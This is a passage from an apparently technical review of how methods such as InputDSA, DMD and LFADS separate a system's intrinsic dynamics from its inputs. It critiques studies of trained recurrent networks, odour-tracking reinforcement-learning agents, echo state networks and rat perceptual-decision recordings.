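| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.19 |
| Input omitted | 0.97 | – |

When the noise in the recorded input is as strong as the signal, $\hat b$ shrinks to about a fifth of its true value. The state already predicts 76 percent of the input's variance, so the recording can add only the other 24 percent, and the noise reduces $\hat b$ by a factor of $0.24/(0.24+1) \approx 0.19$. With a white-noise input, the same noise would only halve $\hat b$. The shortfall in $\hat b$ biases $\hat a$, so a recording that is half noise removes only about a fifth of the bias that comes from ignoring the input.

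The ranking can stay correct despite these errors. For example, three units that keep 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 of their activity, each with this kind of input and an equally noisy recording of it, give estimates of 0.88, 0.91 and 0.96. The distances between the estimates are about a fifth of the true distances, but correlate with them at 0.985. Omitting the input still gives a correlation of 0.98. Three networks on a single scale are an easy case, but the shrinkage is fairly general. Huang and colleagues saw the same bias in their larger networks when they added noise to the input, with the singular values of $B$ shrinking towards zero and the real parts of $A$'s eigenvalues growing.

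Rankings are less reliable when the surrogate's quality differs between recordings. If one laboratory measures the input to the 0.5 unit exactly and another measures it with noise as strong as the signal, their estimates differ by 0.38, almost the true difference of 0.4 between the 0.5 and 0.9 units. This problem didn't arise in the corruption tests because every system in a comparison had the same kind of damage to its input.

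A poor surrogate also makes input operators look alike, because it shrinks them. For example, two units with input weights of 1 and 2 get estimates of 0.19 and 0.38. A useless surrogate can therefore give a low input distance, which complicates Huang and colleagues' proposal to find out what one brain region sends to another by trying several surrogates and picking the one with the lowest distance.

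Movement signals carry the opposite risk, because they are outputs of the circuit. In the earlier example, the recorded unit keeps 0.5 of its activity and receives the activity of a hidden unit that keeps 0.8. If a muscle follows the hidden unit, a researcher who uses muscle activity as the surrogate gets a perfect fit with $a = 0.5$ and $b = 1$. This fit wrongly attributes the circuit's 0.8 to the input.

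### Subtracting the average response

Galgali, Sahani and Mante (2023), in *Residual dynamics resolves recurrent contributions to neural computation*, avoid needing a surrogate by studying how repeated trials differ. They compute the average trajectory across all trials with the same task condition, then analyse the *residuals*, the deviations of single trials from that average.

If $r_k$ is the residual of a linear network on trial $k$, $\bar u$ the average input and $w_k$ the noise inside the network, then

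$$r_k(t+1) = A\,r_k(t) + B\big(u_k(t) - \bar u(t)\big) + w_k(t).$$

When the input is the same on every trial, the middle term is zero, so a regression on residuals estimates $A$ without a record of $u$. In a nonlinear network, small residuals follow the linearization around the average trajectory, so the fitted matrix may change over time.

The method still needs an assumption about the part of the input that varies between trials. If those fluctuations are independent from one moment to the next, they act as extra noise and do not bias the estimate, but if they are autocorrelated, the earlier bias returns. For the unit with $a = 0.5$, input fluctuations with an autocorrelation of 0.5 raise the estimate to 0.8 if they cause all of the residual variance, and to 0.65 if they cause half of it. Slow changes in attention or in the activity of an upstream region could easily have this effect.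 The method would also count random fluctuations as recurrent dynamics if they leave the recorded area, pass through another area and return.

Galgali and colleagues applied the method to recordings from the prefrontal cortex of macaques that reported perceptual decisions by moving their eyes. The residual dynamics changed over time but were always stable, so deviations from the average trajectories decayed. The average trajectories themselves rotated strongly during the eye movements. Galgali and colleagues conclude that inputs from upstream areas drive this rotation.

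A two-unit example shows how such a conclusion can follow. Suppose that deviations halve at each step without turning, so that $A = 0.5\,I$, while the average runs round the four corners of the square. To get from $(1,0)$ to $(0,1)$, the network needs an input effect of

$$B\bar u = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} - 0.5\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -0.5 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

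The argument also applies to nonlinear networks. In any autonomous system $\dot x = f(x)$, the velocity $v = \dot x$ obeys $\dot v = J_f(x)\,v$, and small deviations from the trajectory obey the same equation. If the deviations shrink without turning while the velocity keeps turning, the system can't be autonomous. However, this holds only when $x$ is the complete state. Unrecorded neurons in the same area could also cause the turning, so attributing it to an upstream input requires further evidence.

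The result shows that residuals, unlike averages, can provide evidence in the dispute over rotations in motor cortex. It doesn't settle that dispute, because it concerns a different area and a different movement.

Residuals provide little information about $B$. The difference between the average trajectory and the prediction from $A$ gives only the product $B\bar u$, so we can't tell whether two circuits differ in their input operators or in their inputs. The approach also needs many repeats of each condition, so it can't be used for most free behaviour.

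### Inferring the input from the activity

Another option is to estimate the input and the dynamics together. In *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, the researchers couldn't tell whether a change of context altered the recurrent dynamics or the sensory input to them. They name two methods of this kind as possible ways forward, LFADS (latent factor analysis via dynamical systems) and the newer FINDR.

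LFADS is a neural network with two main parts. A *generator* produces activity from its own recurrent dynamics, and a *controller* infers inputs from the recorded activity and feeds them to the generator. Training adjusts both parts to reproduce the recording and penalizes inferred inputs that depart from a *prior*, an assumed probability distribution for inputs.

The one-unit network shows why the prior decides the result. With $b = 1$, any value of $a$ reproduces the recording exactly if the inferred input is

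$$\hat u(t) = x(t+1) - a\,x(t).$$

Only the penalty distinguishes between these values. Under a prior that treats inputs as independent Gaussian noise, the penalty is the sum of $\hat u(t)^2$. Minimizing this sum is the same regression as DMD, so a method designed to infer inputs gives the same estimate as one that ignores them. For the unit with $a = 0.5$ and an input autocorrelation of 0.9, that estimate is 0.966. A prior with an input autocorrelation of 0.9 gives the correct 0.5, while a prior with an autocorrelation of 0.5 gives 0.9. The penalty is the same in both cases, and both reconstructions are perfect.

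Huang and colleagues suggest that researchers could infer the inputs with another method and then apply InputDSA. In this example, the second step adds nothing, because a regression on $x$ and $\hat u$ returns the same $a$ that the first method used to calculate $\hat u$. The InputDSA distances would then partly reflect differences between the priors.

To find out how well inference works, one needs recordings whose inputs are known. Versteeg, McCart and colleagues (2026), in *Computation-through-Dynamics Toolkit*, provide simulated ones. (The 2025 preprint called it the *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark*.) They trained recurrent networks on five tasks, converted the hidden activity into simulated spikes, and fitted other models to the spikes. Since they know the original networks, they can check the fitted models in three respects:

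- *Reconstruction*: whether the model reproduces the activity, including that of neurons withheld from it.
- *Simplicity*: whether the model has invented features that the original network lacks.
- *Input accuracy*: how much of the variance in the true inputs the inferred inputs explain after the best linear map and shift. They call this score Input $R^2$.

Versteeg and colleagues fitted LFADS models to a 3-bit flip-flop network, varying the strength of the penalty. They used a prior that favoured inputs that are mostly near zero and occasionally large, which suits a task with brief pulses. Many models predicted the withheld neurons well and passed a check for invented features, yet inferred the inputs extremely badly. Some of the inferred inputs resembled the network's state, which can happen under a weak penalty because the controller can supply the whole trajectory without any contribution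 from the generator. The inferred inputs became more accurate as the penalty increased, until it was too strong for the model to fit the activity.

Models could produce trajectories almost identical to the true ones whether or not their inferred inputs were accurate, but only those with accurate inputs had the expected fixed points. The example with poor inputs had no unstable fixed points and none at the corners of the cube, where the original network stores its memories. Versteeg and colleagues call this failure *dynamical misattribution*. Researchers could not detect it by comparing trajectories or by using the two scores they can compute on real data.

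These results show that inference can work when the prior suits the inputs and the penalty has the right strength. In a real experiment, nobody can compute Input $R^2$ to find that strength. Versteeg and colleagues warn that good settings for the flip-flop data are unlikely to carry over to other data, and they have no score that works without the true inputs. They also gave the models the number of input channels, which an experimenter often doesn't know.

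Tasks with feedback look harder still. In one of the five tasks, a network controls a simulated arm and corrects for bumps to the hand. Even a linear model appeared to capture the overall structure of the activity when Versteeg and colleagues gave it the true inputs, although the same kind of model failed on the flip-flop task. Much of that structure may come directly from the inputs, so the match is weak evidence that the linear model has the right dynamics. A 2025 Princeton thesis, *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark extended to Neural ODE Models of Perceptual Decision-Making*, reports a related problem. On a decision task, models could fit the data without preserving the original network's characteristic timescales, which correspond to the eigenvalues used to compare intrinsic dynamics.

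Researchers can also choose the input by hand and test whether the resulting model reproduces the recordings. In *Continuous input drives motor cortical dynamics during reaching*, Schwartz, Mao and Hasse (2026) built networks that combine artificial connections with recorded firing rates, and supplied them with external neurons that become active in episodes. The networks reproduced the recorded neurons' activity and the population's shifts between states during a reach, and Schwartz and colleagues conclude that external input causes those shifts. The models show that such input would be sufficient, but not that the cortex needs it, since a network with stronger recurrence might fit equally well.

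### Perturbing the circuit

A known perturbation can distinguish systems that passive recording cannot, however long the recording. This is true of the unit with $a = 0.5$ and an input autocorrelation of 0.9, and the unit with $a = 0.9$ and an input autocorrelation of 0.5. If an experimenter adds a pulse of size 1 at random moments and averages the change it causes, the first unit's response over successive time steps is $1, 0.5, 0.25$ and the second's is $1, 0.9, 0.81$. The natural input averages out because it is unrelated to the timing of the pulses.

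Adding the pulses to the regression as another input isn't enough. If they are independent from step to step and have the same variance as the unrecorded natural input, DMDc still estimates the first unit's $a$ as 0.84, because the natural input remains correlated with the state. Dividing the average response two steps after a pulse by the average response one step after it gives the correct value of 0.5. Subspace identification with two state variables would recover both 0.5 and 0.9, as delay embedding did, but in the fitted $B$ the pulse would drive only the 0.5 mode, so the 0.9 mode must belong to something the pulse doesn't affect.

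Huang and colleagues, citing 2022 perturbation work by O'Shea and colleagues, propose using such pulses to test models of the brain. An experimenter would stimulate the circuit with light or current, apply the corresponding pulse to the model, and compare both the responses and the intrinsic dynamics. This is a stricter test than matching unperturbed activity. Mante made the related point in a 2020 talk that a full description of the dynamics of residuals predicts the effects of small perturbations. An experimenter could therefore estimate $A$ from residuals and check it against the responses to pulses. Agreement would be good evidence that correlated input fluctuations had not distorted the estimate.

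When a unit's activity feeds back to it through another region, its response to a pulse reflects the whole loop, not the unit alone. Suppose the unit with $a = 0.5$ sends its activity to another region, which returns $-0.3$ times that activity as input. The response then falls to a fifth of its value at each step, instead of a half. In a real circuit the return signal takes time, so feedback affects the earliest part of the response least. An experimenter who can silence the return path can measure the rest of the unit's own response.

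It also matters where the perturbation enters. Kalidindi and colleagues knew exactly when they applied loads to their monkeys' arms, and the responses in motor cortex tended to peak within 200 milliseconds. But a load acts on the limb, and muscles, spinal cord and other brain areas transform the resulting signal before it reaches the cortex, so the load is a precisely timed surrogate for the cortex's input. Such recordings can still help check inferred inputs. The survey *Machine Learning Methods for Studying Latent Neural Activity Dynamics* (2026) describes the Area2-Bump benchmark, which tests whether models can separate the effects of somatosensory perturbations from other activity. If a model infers no input around the time of a bump, something has gone wrong, but correct timing alone wouldn't confirm the rest of the inferred input.

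Experimenters can also stimulate the brain directly instead of going through the body, but the responses can be hard to interpret and fit. In *Disrupting cortico-cerebellar communication impairs dexterity*, experimenters stimulated the pontine nuclei, a relay between cortex and cerebellum, throughout trials in which mice reached for food. Among 139 neurons in the deep cerebellar nuclei, activity was typically similar with and without stimulation, but some cells lost their normal pattern. Averaging over the population would hide those cells. Stimulating for a whole trial also provides few separate responses to fit, and brief pulses at random times would provide more.

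Even with well-timed pulses, the experimenter knows when the laser or electrode was on but not how much current each neuron received, so the size of $B$ is hard to compare between animals. The pulses must be weak enough for a linear description to hold and strong enough to stand out from the natural activity. The response may also depend on what the subject is doing. *Microstimulation of human somatosensory cortex evokes task-dependent, spatially patterned responses* (Shelchkova, Downey and colleagues, 2023) reports that stimulating one area of human cortex affects motor cortex differently in different tasks. A pulse response measured at rest may therefore be the wrong one to compare with a model performing a task.

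## What the comparisons say about trained networks and agents

Researchers who study artificial networks rarely need surrogate inputs, because they can record each network's inputs exactly and often choose them. Most of the comparisons below nevertheless use DSA, which has no input term. This omission matters least when all the networks receive the same inputs, although even a shared input can hide differences. When the inputs differ between groups of networks, a difference in DSA distance may come from the inputs alone.

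### Comparisons without an input term

Networks that learn the same task from different random starts can find different solutions. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained 3,400 plain RNNs to find out what makes these solutions more or less similar. They compared the networks' dynamics using DSA, partly because Guilhot and colleagues had found it more robust to noise than geometric measures and better at detecting differences that matter for behaviour.

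In the basic setting, 50 networks of 128 units learned each of four tasks: the flip-flop, sine-wave generation, comparison of two pulses separated by a delay, and path integration, which means working out position from speed and direction. Training stopped at the same error for every network on a task, so that differences in skill would not be mistaken for differences in mechanism. The team then measured variation at the levels of behaviour, dynamics and weights. For behaviour, they doubled the length of the trial or the delay and measured the spread of the networks' errors. For dynamics, they averaged the DSA distance over all pairs of networks. For weights, they compared the recurrent weight matrices after relabelling the units to match as closely as possible.

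Networks trained on harder tasks had more similar dynamics but less similar weights. Stronger feature learning, meaning that training reshaped a network's internal activity more, had the same effect. Larger networks and structural regularization reduced the variation in both dynamics and weights. Huang, Singh and colleagues interpret the result on harder tasks as support for Cao and Yamins's *contravariance principle*, the idea that a harder task leaves fewer workable solutions.

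Within one version of a task, all the networks receive the same kind of input. But making a task harder usually changes the inputs too, and DSA distances measured under different inputs aren't on the same scale. For example, the one-unit networks with $a = 0.5$ and $a = 0.9$ were 0.4 apart under white noise but only 0.03 apart when both received an input with an autocorrelation of 0.9. The average distance in a population can therefore fall more than tenfold even if none of the networks change.

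The team made tasks harder mainly by adding input and output channels, and in the delay task also by lengthening the delay. With a longer delay, a network spends more of each recording holding a memory, and any network that holds a memory well changes little from one step to the next. That alone could make the networks look more alike.

One test in the study avoids the problem of external inputs by making the delay task harder without changing its inputs. Some networks had to report the size of the difference between the pulses as well as its sign, and the dynamics again became more alike. This is only one test on one task, but it is the study's best evidence that task demands make dynamics more alike. The results on network size, feature learning and regularization are also fairly safe, because none of these changes requires a different input.

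*Phase Codes Emerge in Recurrent Neural Networks Optimized for Modular Arithmetic* (Murray, 2025) describes a wide range of solutions to one simple task. The network receives three integers between 0 and 2 as brief pulses at random times and must report whether their sum is divisible by 3. Murray trained 90 networks of 100 units, using two activation functions, three time constants, three levels of internal noise and five random initializations for each combination. Some networks oscillated and stored the running total in the phase of the oscillation. Each integer shifted the phase by a nearly constant amount, regardless of when it arrived. Other networks moved between attractors arranged in a hexagon, a lattice or a line. The phase-code solution occupied a separate region on a map of DSA distances.

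All the networks learned the same task, and the input is on for only six of the 50 time steps in a trial, which limits how much it can distort the fit. The time constants are a bigger concern because DSA is sensitive to speed. A unit with time constant $\tau$, simulated in steps of 20 milliseconds, keeps a fraction $1 - 20/\tau$ of its activity at each step before any recurrent signal arrives. For Murray's three time constants, that fraction is 0, 0.5 or 0.9. Part of the spread on the map may therefore reflect settings that Murray chose rather than solutions that training found. However, plots of where activity ended up on each trial show several distinct solutions directly, without relying on the map.

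On other tasks, standard training gives much the same solution nearly every time. Qian and Pehlevan (2025) tried to make networks find different solutions in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*. They trained a reference network, then trained a second network with a penalty for activity that could linearly predict the activity of the first. A third network was penalized for activity that could predict either of the first two. They penalized predicting the old network from the new one because, under the reverse penalty, the new network could keep the old solution in a few dimensions and add large amounts of irrelevant activity. They also exempted the activity that drives the output, since every network that solves the task must share it.

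They tried this on context-dependent integration, the 3-bit flip-flop and memory for an angle, and compared the results with 40 ordinary networks per task. The ordinary flip-flop networks had the familiar eight attractors at the corners of a cube. The first alternative network had no stable fixed point at any of the eight output states and relied on oscillations. On the integration task, DSA partly grouped the ordinary networks by the size of their initial weights, but the alternative networks were much farther from all of them than these groups were from one another. The alternatives also behaved differently. For example, on the angle task, the first one did better than the ordinary networks when noise was high and the memory period long, and worse when the memory period was short.

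Qian and Pehlevan probed all the networks with trials of the same task, so the inputs were closely matched. A shared input tends to make networks look alike, so it is unlikely to explain a large distance between them. The networks' fixed points, which they found without DSA, also differ. The main weakness is that each task has only two alternative networks.

The findings of these studies can seem to conflict on whether training on one task leads to one solution. Part of the conflict is about scale, because a two-dimensional map of distances looks equally spread out whether the distances are large or small. Huang, Singh and colleagues provided a reference for judging scale by measuring the distances between sets of trajectories from a single network.

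*Pixels over Symbols* (Bai, Lei and colleagues, 2026) compared networks that received different inputs for the same task, judging whether two objects matched in category, identity or position. Some received images, which first passed through a pretrained vision network, and others received a symbolic list of each object's features. The image-trained networks made errors more like those of human participants. To find out whether the recurrent weights or the inputs were responsible, the team froze the recurrent weights of networks trained on symbols and retrained only the input and output layers on images.

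These hybrid networks' responses correlated with human responses at 0.446, almost the same as the 0.452 for networks trained on images throughout. Networks with untrained recurrent weights reached 0.274 on images, and the original symbol-trained networks reached only 0.082 on symbols. When the DSA fit kept at least five dimensions, the hybrids were no farther from the image-trained networks than image-trained networks from different random starts were from one another. Networks with untrained recurrent weights were far from the image-trained networks. In the opposite swap, which gave symbols to image-trained recurrent weights, the distances stayed larger than those between random starts.

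This design controls the input by showing the hybrids and the image-trained networks the same images, instead of by regression. It shows that the two kinds of network have similar dynamics when images drive them, but the shared images may hide a difference in the intrinsic dynamics of their recurrent weights. The retrained input layers also turned the images into quite different signals from those in the image-trained networks, so the similarity reflects the combined effect of the input layer and recurrent weights. The untrained networks show that DSA could still detect a large difference in recurrent weights, but a subtle one would be hard to detect. Each trial lasted six time steps, so a fit that stacks two steps into each vector gets only four transitions per trial.

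### Agents that follow an odour plume

Experimenters can show two image classifiers the same images, but a moving agent's actions determine much of its input. Huang and colleagues tested InputDSA on such agents, using a simulated environment from earlier work by Singh and colleagues. In a two-dimensional arena, a source releases puffs of odour that spread as the wind carries them away. The wind may change direction during a trial. An artificial fly has to find the source, but it senses only the odour concentration at its location and two components of the wind direction relative to its heading.

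The agent's memory is a plain RNN. Its activity goes to an *actor*, which sets the turning rate and forward speed, and to a *critic*, which estimates future reward and is used only in training. An agent may fail because it can't remember enough between encounters with the odour, or because it responds badly to the odour and wind when it senses them. A memory fault should show up mostly in the intrinsic dynamics, and a response fault mostly in the input operator.

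Huang and colleagues trained 15 agents with deep reinforcement learning and tested each on 200 episodes. They compared the five best agents, which found the source in 20 to 65 percent of episodes, with five that never found it. They used the prediction errors to choose 40 delays and a rank of 50 for SubspaceDMDc.

The successful agents' input operators, which describe their response to input, were significantly more similar to one another and clearly distinct from those of the failed agents. The intrinsic dynamics did not differ significantly between the two groups. Huang and colleagues conclude that tracking a plume depends heavily on rapid responses to wind and odour.

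Huang and colleagues also compared the singular values of $B$, which measure how strongly the input affects the network in different directions. These values fell off more slowly in the successful agents, and they infer that the input directly excites more dimensions of those networks. If $B$ has one column for each of the three input channels, it has at most three singular values, so the claim is about how evenly the input's effect is spread across those few directions. For example, with values of 1, 0.8 and 0.6, different mixtures of odour and wind would push the network in three clearly different directions, whereas with values of 1, 0.3 and 0.1, nearly all mixtures would push it in about the same direction.

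To check whether aligning the fitted models only by rotations and reflections was right, they calculated $\|AA^\top - A^\top A\|_F^2$. This score is zero when a matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors, and it was about 2.5 for the plume models. The earlier two-unit matrix with 0.9 and 0.5 on the diagonal and a 1 in the corner, which amplified a signal by half before it decayed, scores 2.32. Brief amplification may therefore matter in the agents too, and comparing only eigenvalues would miss it.

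The researchers repeated the comparison every 20 updates during training. By the end, the successful agents had more consistent responses to input than the failed agents, which had developed in different directions. Huang and colleagues liken this to the "Anna Karenina principle", that successful systems resemble one another while each failure is different. But they also write that similarity within both groups decreased over training. These statements could both be true if all the agents started out similar and the successful ones moved apart less. Success would then be associated with limited divergence, which is a weaker finding than convergence on a common solution.

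### How far the plume result can be trusted

The two groups are the best and worst performers in a small sample. Leaving out the five agents in between makes a difference easier to see, but the result doesn't show whether the response to input changes gradually with performance. Performance also varies widely within the successful group, whose best agent found the source more than three times as often as its worst.

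Each group of five agents gives ten pairwise distances, which aren't independent. If four failed agents were identical and the fifth lay at a distance of 1 from them, four of the ten distances would be 1 and the average would be 0.4, so a single agent would make the group look diverse. A rank test that treats the ten distances in each group as independent can produce a one-sided p-value as low as 0.000005. A test that shuffles the agents' labels can't produce one below about 0.004, because there are only 252 ways to split ten agents into two labelled groups of five. The difference in input operators might well be significant under the shuffling test too, but p-values calculated from individual distances would overstate the evidence.

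The result for intrinsic dynamics is even weaker. With groups this small, a real difference could easily fail to reach significance. The absence of a group difference also does not mean that the agents share the same intrinsic dynamics. The average distances within and between groups would be about equal if all ten agents had the same dynamics, or if they all had different dynamics unrelated to their success. Comparing the distances with each agent's noise floor would distinguish these cases.

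The choice of fitting method also affects this result. When Huang and colleagues repeated the analysis with DMDc, they found a similar structure in the input operators but not in the intrinsic dynamics. DMDc requires recordings of every unit, which are available for an artificial agent, and it handles feedback better than SubspaceDMDc. The agreement between the two methods therefore strengthens the finding about input operators, but it remains unclear whether the groups differ in their intrinsic dynamics.

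Feedback is the most serious difficulty. A successful agent spends time in the plume, and a failed one may drift away from it, so their networks receive different inputs even if they work in the same way. In the earlier example of a noisy unit with and without feedback, InputDSA gave an input score of 0.13 and a state score of 0.03, although the unit itself was the same. The plume agents show the same pattern, with a clear difference in the response to input and little or none in the intrinsic dynamics.

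The singular values of $B$ also depend on which inputs the agent meets. If a failed agent never meets the odour in the recorded episodes, the odour channel is zero throughout, and the data contain no information about how the network would respond to odour. A least-squares fit with the pseudo-inverse then sets the odour column of $B$ to zero. This leaves $B$ with at most two nonzero singular values instead of three, even if the network would respond to odour exactly as a successful agent's does. If the agent meets the odour only occasionally, the fit estimates the odour column from little data.

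Different inputs can also change the estimates because the network is nonlinear. In a network with a tanh activation function, a unit with little total input passes on small changes at full strength. At a total input of around 1, it passes on only 42 percent of a small change, whether the change comes from outside or from other units. Two identical networks can therefore have different $A$ and $B$ matrices if their units operate in different input ranges.

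All three problems have practical remedies. Researchers can record the wind and odour from a set of episodes and play the same recording to every network, ignoring the networks' actions. If the successful agents still stood out when all the agents received the same input, the difference would have to lie in the networks. Researchers can also check the fitted matrices by calculating the true linearization from an artificial network's weights at each state it visits.

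Huang and colleagues also fit plain DMD, the method behind DSA, to the same agents and plotted the result in an appendix, but their text discusses only the repeat with DMDc, so it doesn't address whether leaving out the input changes the conclusion. If DSA separated the groups, a researcher using it would attribute to recurrent dynamics a difference that InputDSA places in the response to input. If it didn't, InputDSA would have found something that DSA missed. Either result would be a good argument for InputDSA, but the paper makes neither argument. One can infer from the theory that InputDSA corrected a mistaken conclusion about these agents, but the paper doesn't demonstrate this.

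### Reservoirs with fixed connections

In October 2026, Mai and Clarke applied InputDSA to a larger set of agents in *Analyzing the Dynamics of WSBM-based Echo State Networks using InputDSA*. An *echo state network* has a recurrent part, the *reservoir*, whose connections stay fixed while training adjusts only the layers that read its activity. To test whether brain-like wiring affects a reservoir's dynamics, Mai and Clarke generated the connections with a weighted stochastic block model (WSBM). This model divides the units into communities and sets the probability and strength of connections between each pair of communities.

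They selected 100 reservoirs, 20 from each of five classes. Connections were strongest within communities in one class and between communities in another. The other three classes had a core and a periphery, a mixture of patterns, or random wiring. They used only structural measures, such as clustering, to select the reservoirs, because selecting for different dynamics would have made a finding of different dynamics circular. Each reservoir then served as the memory of an agent that learned to move a simulated body.

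The agents' performance varied widely. Total reward ranged from 221 to 3,010 for a hopping body, from 124 to 1,891 for a walking one, and from 18 to 129 for a swimming one. Structure didn't predict these differences. Across all 4,950 pairs of reservoirs, the rank correlation between structural distance and difference in reward never exceeded 0.012 in absolute value.

Mai and Clarke then used InputDSA to compare the ten best and the ten worst reservoirs. With N4SID, the algorithm inside SubspaceDMDc, the joint distances for the swimming task exceeded $10^6$. They suspect that N4SID produced nearly singular matrices because reservoirs operate close to the point where activity becomes chaotic. Feedback may also have contributed, because the recorded input included the agent's previous action, which depends on the reservoir's earlier state. They switched to DMDc, a reasonable choice because they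 had recorded the reservoir's full state, and it gave stable distances. In another test, InputDSA failed when a single smooth time series drove the reservoirs. They attribute this failure to the input having too few dimensions.

Mai and Clarke conclude from the DMDc distances that successful reservoirs converge on a common form of intrinsic dynamics, while failing ones vary widely in how they handle input. They regard this as confirming the Anna Karenina principle. They support the claim with distance matrices but no significance test.

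Training can't have brought the reservoirs' connections together, because it never changes them. The state $V$ of a reservoir with a tanh activation function follows

$$V(t+1) = (1-\alpha)\,V(t) + \alpha \tanh\big(\gamma W_{\mathrm{in}}\,s(t) + \rho W V(t)\big),$$

where $s$ is the input, $\alpha$ sets how quickly the units respond, and $\gamma$ and $\rho$ scale the input and the recurrent connections. When activity and input are small, this gives

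$$A = (1-\alpha)I + \alpha\rho W, \qquad B = \alpha\gamma W_{\mathrm{in}}.$$

Training changes neither matrix. If the successful reservoirs really have similar intrinsic dynamics, then either reservoirs of a certain kind were better suited to the task from the start, or the successful agents drove their reservoirs into a similar range of activity through their inputs.

Mai and Clarke could test the first explanation without fitting anything. Their connection matrices $W$ are symmetric, so the best rotation pairs the sorted eigenvalues, and the distance between two $A$ matrices can be calculated directly from the weights. The reservoirs can also differ less than their varied wiring suggests, because Mai and Clarke scaled every $W$ to have the same largest absolute eigenvalue. For example, if $\alpha = 0.5$ and the largest absolute eigenvalue of $W$ is 0.9 after scaling, all the eigenvalues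 of $A$ lie between 0.05 and 0.95.

The inputs of the two groups were almost certain to differ, because each reservoir's input included the previous action and reward, and Mai and Clarke had sorted the reservoirs by reward. Successful agents also move in similar ways, so they will sense similar things. In two further environments, where performance varied little, all the reservoirs had similar dynamics. This fits the claim that the task shapes the dynamics, but it would also happen if similar behaviour produced similar inputs.

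The fit may also have a timing problem. It predicts the next state from the present state and $s(t)$, but Mai and Clarke describe the present state as the one the reservoir reaches after processing $s(t)$. If so, the input that produces the next state is $s(t+1)$, which the fit leaves out. For a one-unit network whose input has autocorrelation $r$, this mistake would leave the estimate of $a$ correct but change the estimate of $b$ to $rb$. Two identical networks would then get different input operators if one agent moved smoothly and the other jerkily. The reservoir equation in their appendix uses the correct timing, so the error may be only in the description.

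Each reservoir also had only one training run, so, as Mai and Clarke acknowledge, the differences in reward mix the effect of the wiring with chance variation in training. A reservoir may have landed among the ten worst because its policy trained badly, rather than because of its recurrent dynamics. Several runs per reservoir would show how often this happens.

Mai and Clarke present their results as agreeing with the plume analysis, but the two studies agree only on responses to input, not on intrinsic dynamics. Huang and colleagues found no significant difference in intrinsic dynamics between successful and failed agents, whereas Mai and Clarke report that the successful reservoirs were alike in their intrinsic dynamics as well. The fitting method could explain the discrepancy, because the plume result came from SubspaceDMDc and the intrinsic pattern changed when Huang and colleagues used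 DMDc. A more basic difference is that training shaped the recurrent weights of the plume agents but not those of the reservoirs.

These two studies appear to be the only published applications of InputDSA to reinforcement-learning agents, and both use small networks in simulated bodies or arenas.

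## What the comparisons say about neural recordings

The main application of InputDSA to neural recordings uses a task in which rats listen to clicks whose timing they can't influence, so it avoids one problem with the plume agents.

### A decision between left and right clicks

Luo, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Transitions in dynamical regime and neural mode during perceptual decisions*, trained rats to keep their noses in a central port while loudspeakers on the left and right played randomly timed clicks for 0.2 to 1 second. A rat earned water by turning to the side with more clicks. The two sides averaged 39 and 1 clicks per second on the easiest trials, and 26 and 14 on the hardest. The team recorded from six regions of the frontal cortex and striatum (a deeper structure involved in choosing actions) in 12 rats over 115 sessions.

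They first fitted FINDR, a neural network that reduces the activity to a few variables $z$ and learns a rule for their rate of change,

$$\dot z = F(z,u) + \eta,$$

where $u$ marks a left click, a right click or silence, and $\eta$ is noise. The intrinsic dynamics are $F(z,0)$, and a click adds $F(z,u) - F(z,0)$. Random clicks suit this purpose, because the responses to clicks reveal the second part and the gaps between clicks reveal the first.

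Two variables were enough to describe the activity. Early in a decision, the clicks moved the state more than the intrinsic dynamics did. Later, the intrinsic dynamics dominated and carried the state in a largely perpendicular direction, so the average trajectory bent. Luo and colleagues proposed that the switch marks the moment when the rat commits to a choice.

To find that moment on single trials, they built a simpler model. A single variable adds up the clicks,

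$$z(t+1) = z(t) + u(t) + \eta(t),$$

until it reaches a bound at $+B$ or $-B$, and then stays there. Each neuron has one weight for $z$ before the bound and another after it, so reaching the bound changes the pattern of activity across the population. The *neurally inferred time of commitment*, or nTc, is the moment when the model assigns more than 80 percent probability to $z$ being at a bound. Luo and colleagues could identify it on about 35 percent of trials. Its timing varied widely, relative both to the first click and to the rat's movement.

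If the rat has decided by the nTc, later clicks shouldn't affect its choice. Clicks influenced the choice until the nTc, when their influence dropped abruptly to zero. This is good evidence, but the test isn't fully independent of the model, which locates the nTc using the clicks and the final choice as well as the spikes. A run of clicks towards the chosen side makes it more likely that $z$ has just reached the bound, so the model would tend to place the nTc after such runs even if the spikes were uninformative. But the spikes clearly contribute a lot, because the estimate is far less precise without them.

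### The dynamics before and after the switch

Huang and colleagues applied InputDSA to the four rats with more than 15 sessions each. They counted spikes in 50-millisecond bins, smoothed the counts, and reduced them to three dimensions with Isomap, which tries to preserve distances along the curved surface on which the data lie. The inputs were the numbers of left and right clicks in each bin. They fitted SubspaceDMDc, with five delays and a rank of six, to the activity before and after commitment.

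After commitment, the eigenvalues of $A$ fell off more slowly from largest to smallest. Huang and colleagues described this falloff with a power-law exponent, which was 12.60 before commitment and 6.03 after it in a sample fit. The norm of $A$ rose and the norm of $B$ fell. The controllability energy, their name for the size of the Gramian, fell by a median of 47.6 percent, with a standard error of 15.2. They conclude that input controls the population while it accumulates evidence, and that the population then holds the decision through its own dynamics, as Luo and colleagues had proposed.

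The exponent is weak evidence that activity lasts longer. Eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.45 fall off in the same proportion as 0.5 and 0.25, so they give the same exponent, although activity lasts much longer in the first case. (The formula in the paper, $\lambda_i \propto (i/N)^\beta$ with the eigenvalues in descending order, also can't be right as printed, because for positive $\beta$ it rises with $i$.)

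The fall in controllability energy can't come from longer-lasting activity either. For a one-unit network, the Gramian is

$$W = \frac{b^2}{1-a^2},$$

which grows as $a$ approaches 1. Huang and colleagues instead write that smaller eigenvalues imply greater controllability, which is the wrong way round. If $a$ rises from 0.90 to 0.93, for example, $W$ rises by 41 percent. For $W$ to fall by 47.6 percent despite this, $b$ has to shrink by 39 percent. In a larger network, the energy could also fall because the input shifts from slow modes to fast ones. Either way, the explanation lies in how the input enters the network.

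The simpler model of Luo and colleagues also predicts a weaker $B$. In that model, clicks stop having any effect once $z$ reaches the bound, but $z$ keeps all of its value from one step to the next both before and after that point. The model therefore gives no reason to expect longer-lasting intrinsic dynamics after commitment.

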